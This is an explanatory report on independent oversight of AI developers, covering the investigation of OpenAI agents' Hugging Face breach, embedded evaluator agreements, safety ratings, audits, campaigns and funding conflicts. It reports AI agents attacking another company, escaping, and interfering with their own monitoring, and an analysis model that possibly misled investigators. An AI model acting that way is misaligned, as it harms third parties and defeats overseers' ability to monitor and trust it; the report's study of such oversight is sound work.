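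OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity. On the third they received a much more complete set, which brought the total to about 1,300, and they substantially revised their report. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis.

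OpenAI could have refused the second and third visits, so the fact that it allowed them is some evidence that the staff handling the investigation wanted it to succeed. But a public report based on the first visit alone would have relied on a small sample that OpenAI had selected, and readers could not have known what a fuller set contained.

The investigators had more data but still could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues said it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and made mistakes that they missed for some time. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

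OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators reported one redaction, about how the company had trained and used the internal model, and said that OpenAI had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. METR said it made no changes to tone in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, where OpenAI had a formal right of approval.

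The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. But they acknowledged, according to Reuters, that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This could happen without any threat from OpenAI, because evaluators who hope to be invited again, or who want other companies to follow the example, have a reason to be gentle with the first company that lets them in.

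### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same day that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, then signed a public letter setting out what they thought the pledges should mean. It listed evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control over findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' body, also publishes a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for evaluators' work.

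On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that companies should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow this delay, and it protects the public when a flaw is dangerous. It also lets the company announce a fix at the same time as the problem.

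A week later, the White House Accord gave independent evaluation political backing by including it among its four measures, but the one-page document did not cover how to carry out the reviews.

Control over publication was the hardest point to agree on. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said the claim that it sought strict editorial control did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports and would redact only confidential information.

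The companies had good reason to be cautious, because an embedded evaluator may see how a company trains its models and could carry that knowledge to a rival. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. However, the information a company regards as a trade secret is often what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Details of a training method, for example, may explain why a model deceives people.

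Apollo Research has argued that trusted outside evaluators can help companies with this problem by examining sensitive material and publishing only a conclusion, which could give the developer credibility without exposing the material. Apollo also thinks outsiders can build expertise in detecting scheming by working with several developers, while a single company has little commercial reason to build it. A ban on working at two companies at once would protect secrets but weaken this advantage, especially if an evaluator has only a few people with the right skills.

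### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI eventually signed agreements with four organisations. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce is reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour.

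Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete public terms. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms for the other three evaluators from their statements and OpenAI's.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Four months, with six staff | Unclear; two assessments planned | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
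| **Access** | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Versions of the model from one training run, with records of its training, tests and misbehaviour | A few models, including at least one internal model; their raw reasoning; selected tests and past transcripts | Models' inner workings, including during training |
| **Staff contact** | Approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
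| **Pay** | Unclear | None, under METR's standard policy | None; OpenAI covers computing | Unclear |
| **Redaction** | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| **Publication** | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only | Findings as the work goes on |

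Apollo and Transluce both won the right to tell readers how their work was limited. Transluce will list what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and will describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. Apollo can explain how redactions weakened its evidence. OpenAI can still refuse requests, but it may then have to explain why in public. In the monitoring exercise that summer, the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own.

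Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. But employees are most useful when they reveal something undocumented, and then Apollo might have no other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so.

Transluce cannot publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models. This matters because the Hugging Face breach mostly involved such a model. But Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Paul Christiano joined in September. Transluce can also ask the committee to consider disputes over access. The committee could act on a finding the public never sees, but outsiders would then struggle to tell whether it had.

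Goodfire acts more like a supplier than a critic. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but the public should expect less independent criticism from it than from the other three. How much money affects evaluators' independence is a larger question that also involves their donors.

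### "Employee-like access" in practice

The signed terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

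In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to a company's code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and approve the members of many of the teams.

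Tomek Korbak, who helped lead the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, was one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October. He had been the company's technical contact for the two organisations investigating the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has a grievance against OpenAI, but he knows better than most critics what outside investigators need.

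OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A company spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors had "deep access" to the tools and models that mattered most for checking current safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

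It is reasonable for OpenAI to start with a limited trial, because it has to learn how to protect its secrets and the evaluators have to learn how the company works. But this does not explain why Altman promised more in September. If he meant employee-like access as a long-term aim, he could have said so then, or in November OpenAI could have set a date for it.

In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI's limits on access were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

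If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo would struggle to confirm the first claim it is supposed to test, that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions. Evidence from one part of the training could reveal a problem, but it could not rule out problems in the rest. Apollo's willingness to complain during the pilot suggests that it is independent, and makes it harder for OpenAI to present the final reports as evidence that nothing is wrong.

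Anthropic has announced less detail about its programme. It chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in September it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new to the work, it could approve Faculty's reports, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control. Anthropic has said it would use this power while an evaluator learned how its models operate, but new evaluators may be the least confident about disagreeing with the company.

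### Researchers without an invitation

Embedded assessors are a small group, and the company chooses them. Most other researchers have to test a model as ordinary customers, under terms of service that often forbid attempts to make it misbehave. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies for a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people who did safety research in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly. They also asked companies to stop suspending researchers' accounts for this work.

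The letter's supporters argued that a company's own access programme was a poor substitute, because the company decides who takes part and may favour researchers it likes. The main objection to a safe harbour is that a malicious user could claim to be doing research. A safe harbour therefore has to distinguish genuine researchers from malicious users by their conduct, such as whether they reported the flaw privately and avoided harming anyone.

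Companies have mostly responded with rewards for finding particular flaws. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering selected researchers up to $15,000 for a general method of getting round one of its safety systems. In July 2025 OpenAI offered accepted participants $25,000 for a similar flaw in ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. Participants in these schemes get permission and money, but the company still chooses the researchers and the question. The schemes don't protect people who want to study other questions, such as whether a chatbot treats some groups of people unfairly.

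Events in 2026 strengthened the case for research that companies have not invited. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that AI companies often disclosed incidents involving escaped agents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Uninvited researchers cannot see a company's training records, but they can publish without sending the company a draft, and they have no access for it to withdraw.

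### Why the companies agreed

Evaluators were asking for deeper access, and companies were starting to give it, before anyone knew about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described outside assessments as a way to check the company's safety claims and find its blind spots. In May 2026 METR recommended regular assessments across the industry. It had also drawn on an exercise, initiated by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which outsiders worked inside Anthropic to test its defences.

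The monitoring exercise at OpenAI began on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its part in the breach. A company is unlikely to arrange for outsiders to read its internal code within a day or two, so OpenAI had probably agreed to the exercise earlier. If so, OpenAI had the idea of admitting evaluators before the breach, but the breach made it far more urgent and gave METR and Redwood a serious incident to investigate.

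Rivalry best explains how quickly Altman made his pledge and how much he promised. Amodei had just committed Anthropic, and if Altman had said nothing, OpenAI would have looked less willing than its main competitor to accept scrutiny, two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Everyone could compare the two pledges the day they were made, but the contract terms came out gradually and took effort to compare, so the same pressure did less to improve them.

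Political pressure was growing at the same time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said at a conference in September that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Members of Congress were discussing a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Such a bill gives companies an incentive to show that voluntary assessment works, and to help set the terms of assessment before lawmakers do.

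Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its agreements with the evaluators. It was the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks. He accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing and creating a public nuisance, and said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 known incidents. His office argued that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. California is asking a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI pay penalties and give up related profits.

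OpenAI responded that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. A spokesperson cited the independent reports on the breach among the steps the company had taken, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Legal pressure can thus make outside evaluation more attractive to companies, because they can present their decision to let in independent investigators as evidence of good faith.

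It can also make companies more guarded. Bonta used OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to interfere with their monitoring. A company's lawyers may conclude that an evaluator's frank report could become evidence in a later lawsuit, and press for narrower access or more redactions.

The breach, the rivalry with Anthropic and the political pressure explain why OpenAI wanted to announce a programme in autumn 2026, but they explain less about the evaluators' work there. METR's questions had already shaped the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo is now putting into practice its argument that outsiders should scrutinise training, and Transluce will assess OpenAI's terms against a standard that evaluators wrote.

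## Public ratings, audits and campaigns

Raters and campaigners do not need an invitation from a company because they work mainly from public information. They address customers, journalists and the company's own staff. Few of these readers will study a long safety framework, but anyone can see from a table of grades that one developer does less on safety than its rival. Customers and job-seeking researchers may then choose the rival.

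Ratings can also help employees who already want a change, since they can tell their managers that a competitor scored higher. When the Future of Life Institute first graded AI developers in 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". He hoped outside pressure would strengthen safety teams, whom colleagues might otherwise treat as a nuisance.

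### The Gender Shades audit

The best measurements of what publicity can do come from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared error rates by sex and skin type because a good average can hide bad results for one group.

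The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies, then published them with the companies' names.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the companies' updated products in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
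|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies in the first audit reduced their error rates within months, with the largest improvements for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had focused on. Amazon, which was not in that audit, still had an error rate for darker-skinned women close to Megvii's and IBM's earlier rates. Studies of AI developers usually lack this kind of comparison between companies that faced outside pressure and similar companies that did not.

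The comparison has limits. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows whether those products were also getting better. The named companies may have started work on the problem before the audit. They also knew which test they had failed, so some of the gain may not have carried over to other photographs. But prior work seems a less likely explanation because all three improved so much, and so soon after the publicity.

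Error rates were unusually easy to change. A company could collect more photographs of darker-skinned women, retrain its model and release the new version without changing how most of its staff worked. Customers got a better product, and outsiders could confirm the improvement by rerunning the test. An internal safety norm is harder to change because many people have to follow it repeatedly, even when it delays a launch, and outsiders rarely see whether they do.

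Lower error rates also did not settle whether companies should sell face recognition to the police. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted such sales only in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. The audit had helped make the technology controversial, but it took this much larger public movement to change the companies' sales policies.

### Grading AI developers

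The best-known rating of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gather company documents, news reports and the results of standard safety tests, and send each company a survey.

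Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the domains they know, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score out of 4.3. The reviewers apply absolute standards, so every company could do well.

In the 2024 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C. The other five companies got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed. The two latest editions can be compared more closely, and the scores for the earlier of the two come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

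| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, and the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use, between the two editions. Meta's rise and the falls at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take more seriously. No company scored above D+ in existential safety in July 2026.

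Not every company answers the institute's survey. Five of eight answered it for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025). Five of nine answered it for the next edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI did not answer that one, though it had answered before.

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, has a narrower test: whether a company's published safety framework identifies risks thoroughly, sets measurable limits, plans adequate safeguards and assigns responsibility. It can do this without the company's help. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and described none as better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024.

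The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, though its own reviewers do the scoring. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they were fully independent.

Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch in 2024 without funding and did the work alone. He listed actions that companies should take to prevent an AI catastrophe, looked for public evidence that companies were taking them, and weighted each criterion by how important and how informative it was. He judged companies more harshly than the institute did on the hardest problems. No company scored above 8% for preparing for models that scheme, or above 5% for preparing to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers.

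His scores also did not follow the usual ranking. On sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. On planning for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind led with 26% and OpenAI got zero. A single overall grade hides such differences, which a company could use to see where it lags.

On the site, Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he stood by the words more than the figures. When he announced the 2025 version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why, in that case, the site featured so many numbers. He replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

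Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. He wrote in a notice there that he might return or hand it over to someone else, but gave no reason for stopping. A company that improved in response to his criticism after that date would have got no credit for it on the site. Ratings need regular updates to keep pressure on companies, and an unfunded project that depends on one person may not last long enough to provide them.

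### What the grades have changed

Of the changes the AI Safety Index may have caused, Meta's improvement is the most plausible. Meta published a fuller safety framework in 2026, and the institute credited it with more detail on how the company identifies risks. But the institute also observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were all updating their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so Meta needed a better framework regardless of the index.

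The survey has had a more traceable effect, because companies wrote their answers for the institute, which published them in full. The 2026 version asks 16 questions about whistleblowing and six about outside testing before release. It also asks whether outside evaluators have financial ties to the company. OpenAI's earlier account of who had tested its o3 model came from this survey. Outsiders can later check the claims in such answers, though a company can describe its existing practice without changing it.

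Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause despite the grades, and the institute's reviewers wrote that this "moving goalpost" had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

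In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but its grade for safety frameworks still rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. The reviewers had reasons to give it credit, including the framework's detail and its commitments to outside audits, and they told Anthropic to restore the pledge. But a reader who saw only the grade would have thought Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

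Comparing companies also puts less pressure on them when rivals weaken their safety commitments together. Anthropic stayed in first place, so no competitor could use the ranking to win customers or recruits from it. Tegmark did not expect grades to be enough, and he told Fortune that the lack of regulation was to blame for the companies' poor results.

### Do ratings reward disclosure instead of safety?

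Critics of ratings object that a careful but secretive company can score worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. Wang and colleagues' study, which scored companies on their White House commitments, shows how this can happen. They took the wording of their indicators from the commitments. For example, they turned the promise on societal risks into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

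They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so a company's silence counted as failure. The yes-or-no scoring also gave a modest programme as much credit as an excellent one.

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. They may well have taken their commitments more seriously, but their work also produces the kinds of documents that the study counted. Apple, which came last, had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date. Some of the other signatories mostly did not develop models, so a commitment to protect model weights fit them poorly.

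The Future of Life Institute similarly acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or simply says little about them. It cannot judge how much companies spend on protecting model weights, and it has to assume that their official reports are true. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company can thus raise its mark slightly by cooperating with the institute or supporting its campaigns.

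Wang and colleagues reply that companies control their own scores because they decide what to publish, and that it is fair to rely on the same kind of source for every company. They accept that security can justify some secrecy but think most companies could reveal more without harming themselves. They recommend that future commitments require each company to report publicly on what it has done, perhaps six months after signing.

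The institute defends its index on the grounds that some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of independent safety tests, and the index also counts journalists' investigations. Such evidence helps most in assessing how released models behave, and much less in assessing security and internal practices, for which outsiders have little besides the companies' own statements.

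The objection is therefore right about what the scores measure, but they are still useful. Disclosure is itself a safety norm, and without it outsiders couldn't notice a broken promise. However, readers may mistake a grade for a measure of something else. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business customers that the scores did not certify how safely a model performs in use. Raters could reduce the confusion by giving separate marks for what a company claims and what has been independently confirmed.

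### The call to publish whistleblowing policies

Campaigners usually ask for one change instead of grading everything a company does. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who want to raise concerns about AI companies, led other groups in calling on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. These policies describe where employees can report a danger and how the company will protect them if they do. Once a policy is public, outsiders can check whether it covers safety problems that break no law, and applicants can read it before taking a job.

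OpenAI had already published its policy in October 2024, so the campaign did not prompt that decision. Journalists and former employees did more to bring it about. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a reference page written before California's new protections for whistleblowers began in January 2026, attributed the policy's publication to media pressure and listed no other company that had published its policy in full.

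The campaign had at best partly succeeded by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which assessed the whistleblowing policies with help from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, was still telling Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to adopt and publish one. It gave Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality but complained that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. If so, Meta's policy is an example of decoupling, and publishing it would not have made employees much safer.

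It is harder to tell what prompted anything companies have done since January 2026. California now bars the largest developers from punishing staff responsible for safety who report catastrophic risks, and requires them to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Companies had to prepare for these rules while the campaign was under way.

### The coalition against OpenAI's restructuring

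In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would have received shares and given up control of the business. Opponents argued that the nonprofit needed control to put safety ahead of investors, and that no payment could make up for losing it.

The opponents were a loose coalition with different concerns. Encode filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's request that a court block the change. More than 60 California nonprofits and foundations, many of them worried mainly about OpenAI's charitable assets, petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. They asked Bonta and Delaware's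 attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to keep the nonprofit in charge.

The campaigners appealed to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, because both oversee charities in their states. The attorneys general could take OpenAI to court, while the campaigners could use only publicity and argument.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Companies seldom acknowledge outside pressure so directly, but the statement does not show how much each influenced the decision. The April letter did not start the legal scrutiny, since Jennings had told a court in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan. More plausibly, the campaigners gave the officials arguments and evidence from former insiders,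 and made it harder to approve the original plan quietly.

They kept campaigning over the summer, when OpenAI subpoenaed several of them. In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring on conditions that OpenAI had accepted. The nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors, who would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee would keep the power to halt the release of a model. OpenAI would also notify the attorneys general of major changes.

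The campaigners mainly demanded that the nonprofit keep control of OpenAI, and they deserve part of the credit for that outcome. Credit for the detailed safety conditions belongs to the attorneys general, who negotiated them and could have sued if OpenAI refused. The conditions therefore resulted from legal compulsion, even though voluntary groups had called for officials to act.

The campaigners also lost on important points. OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns it had introduced in 2019, and the nonprofit ended up with about a quarter of the company's shares. Some members of the coalition had wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to an independent organisation. Others doubted that the nonprofit's control would have much effect, since nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board.

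## When the outsiders' money comes from the developers

In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits. One of them, PICO California, belonged to the coalition that had campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that PICO would get $450,000, with no limits on its advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity. PICO's director said it would stay in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation. The grant evidently did not silence PICO, but it gave the group a reason to value OpenAI's goodwill, which is one way a developer can influence the outsiders who are trying to change it.

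### How developers' money reaches outsiders

Grants are the most visible way that developers fund outsiders. In late 2025 OpenAI offered $2 million for research on AI's harms. Some critics called this "grantwashing" because they feared that small grants would give researchers conflicts of interest and leave the largest risks unstudied. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would donate $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with research on the technology's effects, according to Fortune (2026). Such research can be honest and useful and still suit the company, because the company chose the subject. A study of job losses, for example, will not show whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

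Developers also let evaluators use their models for free. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" (companies bill for model use by the token) for its evaluations, research and engineering. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that the free tokens and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

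Other evaluators sell their services. Accenture, whose subsidiary Faculty is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had already warned about this kind of arrangement, citing Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. Nobody has shown that Accenture has been lenient with Anthropic, but it could lose other business if their relationship deteriorates.

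Shares and job prospects can give individual researchers conflicts of interest. A researcher who leaves a developer for an evaluator may still hold company shares that can't be sold for some time, and so may profit if the former employer does well. Someone who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to offend it. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, so it competes directly with those companies for staff. A rule against all such ties would exclude much of the available talent. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked in the nuclear industry, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess during their careers.

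### How much money there is

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36,566,000, according to grant records cited in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical 2026 essay, cites tax filings showing that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. At that rate of spending, the new grant would last more than 12 years. Redwood presumably plans to grow, but its ability to do so has depended on one foundation.

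METR has more donors. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced about $17 million from a group of funders brought together by the organisation behind TED talks. It received $13.6 million in 2024. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. Donors may pay those commitments over several years, so METR's annual income has not necessarily risen fivefold. The money makes it easier for METR to turn down work on bad terms, but it can't secure access that a company refuses to give.

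The OpenAI Foundation could soon spend far more than either group. On 24 March 2026 it said it would give away $1 billion over the following year. *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* (Klein, 2026) lists the areas as health research, AI resilience, displaced workers and children's mental health. The foundation had earlier pledged an initial $25 billion, with no timetable, for health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". Resilience could include outside checks on AI developers, but it could equally mean helping hospitals and power companies defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks.

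*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) contains the best-known forecast of future giving. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money using the companies' May 2026 valuations.

| Source | Calculation | Assets for philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | About $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a $900 billion company | About $90 billion |
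| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, adjusted for Anthropic's growth from $350 billion to $900 billion | About $60 billion |
| Total | | About $370 billion |

Ransohoff then assumed that the donors would spend 10% a year, which gives $37 billion a year. If both companies lost half their value, that would fall to $18.5 billion. If their value doubled and donors spent 15% a year, it would rise to $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounded to about $100 billion.

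The rate of giving is just as uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said that wealthy Americans had historically given away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At those rates, $370 billion would yield about $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich also saw a case for a much higher rate, because donors who expect AI to transform the world soon may want to spend their money before it does. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, found Ransohoff's numbers reasonable as rough orders of magnitude but warned that they depended on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies.

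Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but even a small share would greatly increase its funding. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Five per cent of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion, more than twice that amount.

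TNW concluded that if AI shares crashed, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just when the checks might be needed most. Something similar happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that about $32 million a year in AI safety grants disappeared. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's administrators later sold the stake for $884 million to help repay customers (Fortune, 2025).

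### Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving has close ties to Anthropic, though Anthropic does not own or control it. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-founder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists him among the foundation's key people, alongside Berger and the main donors. The entry may be out of date, and it does not establish that he has any say over current AI grants.

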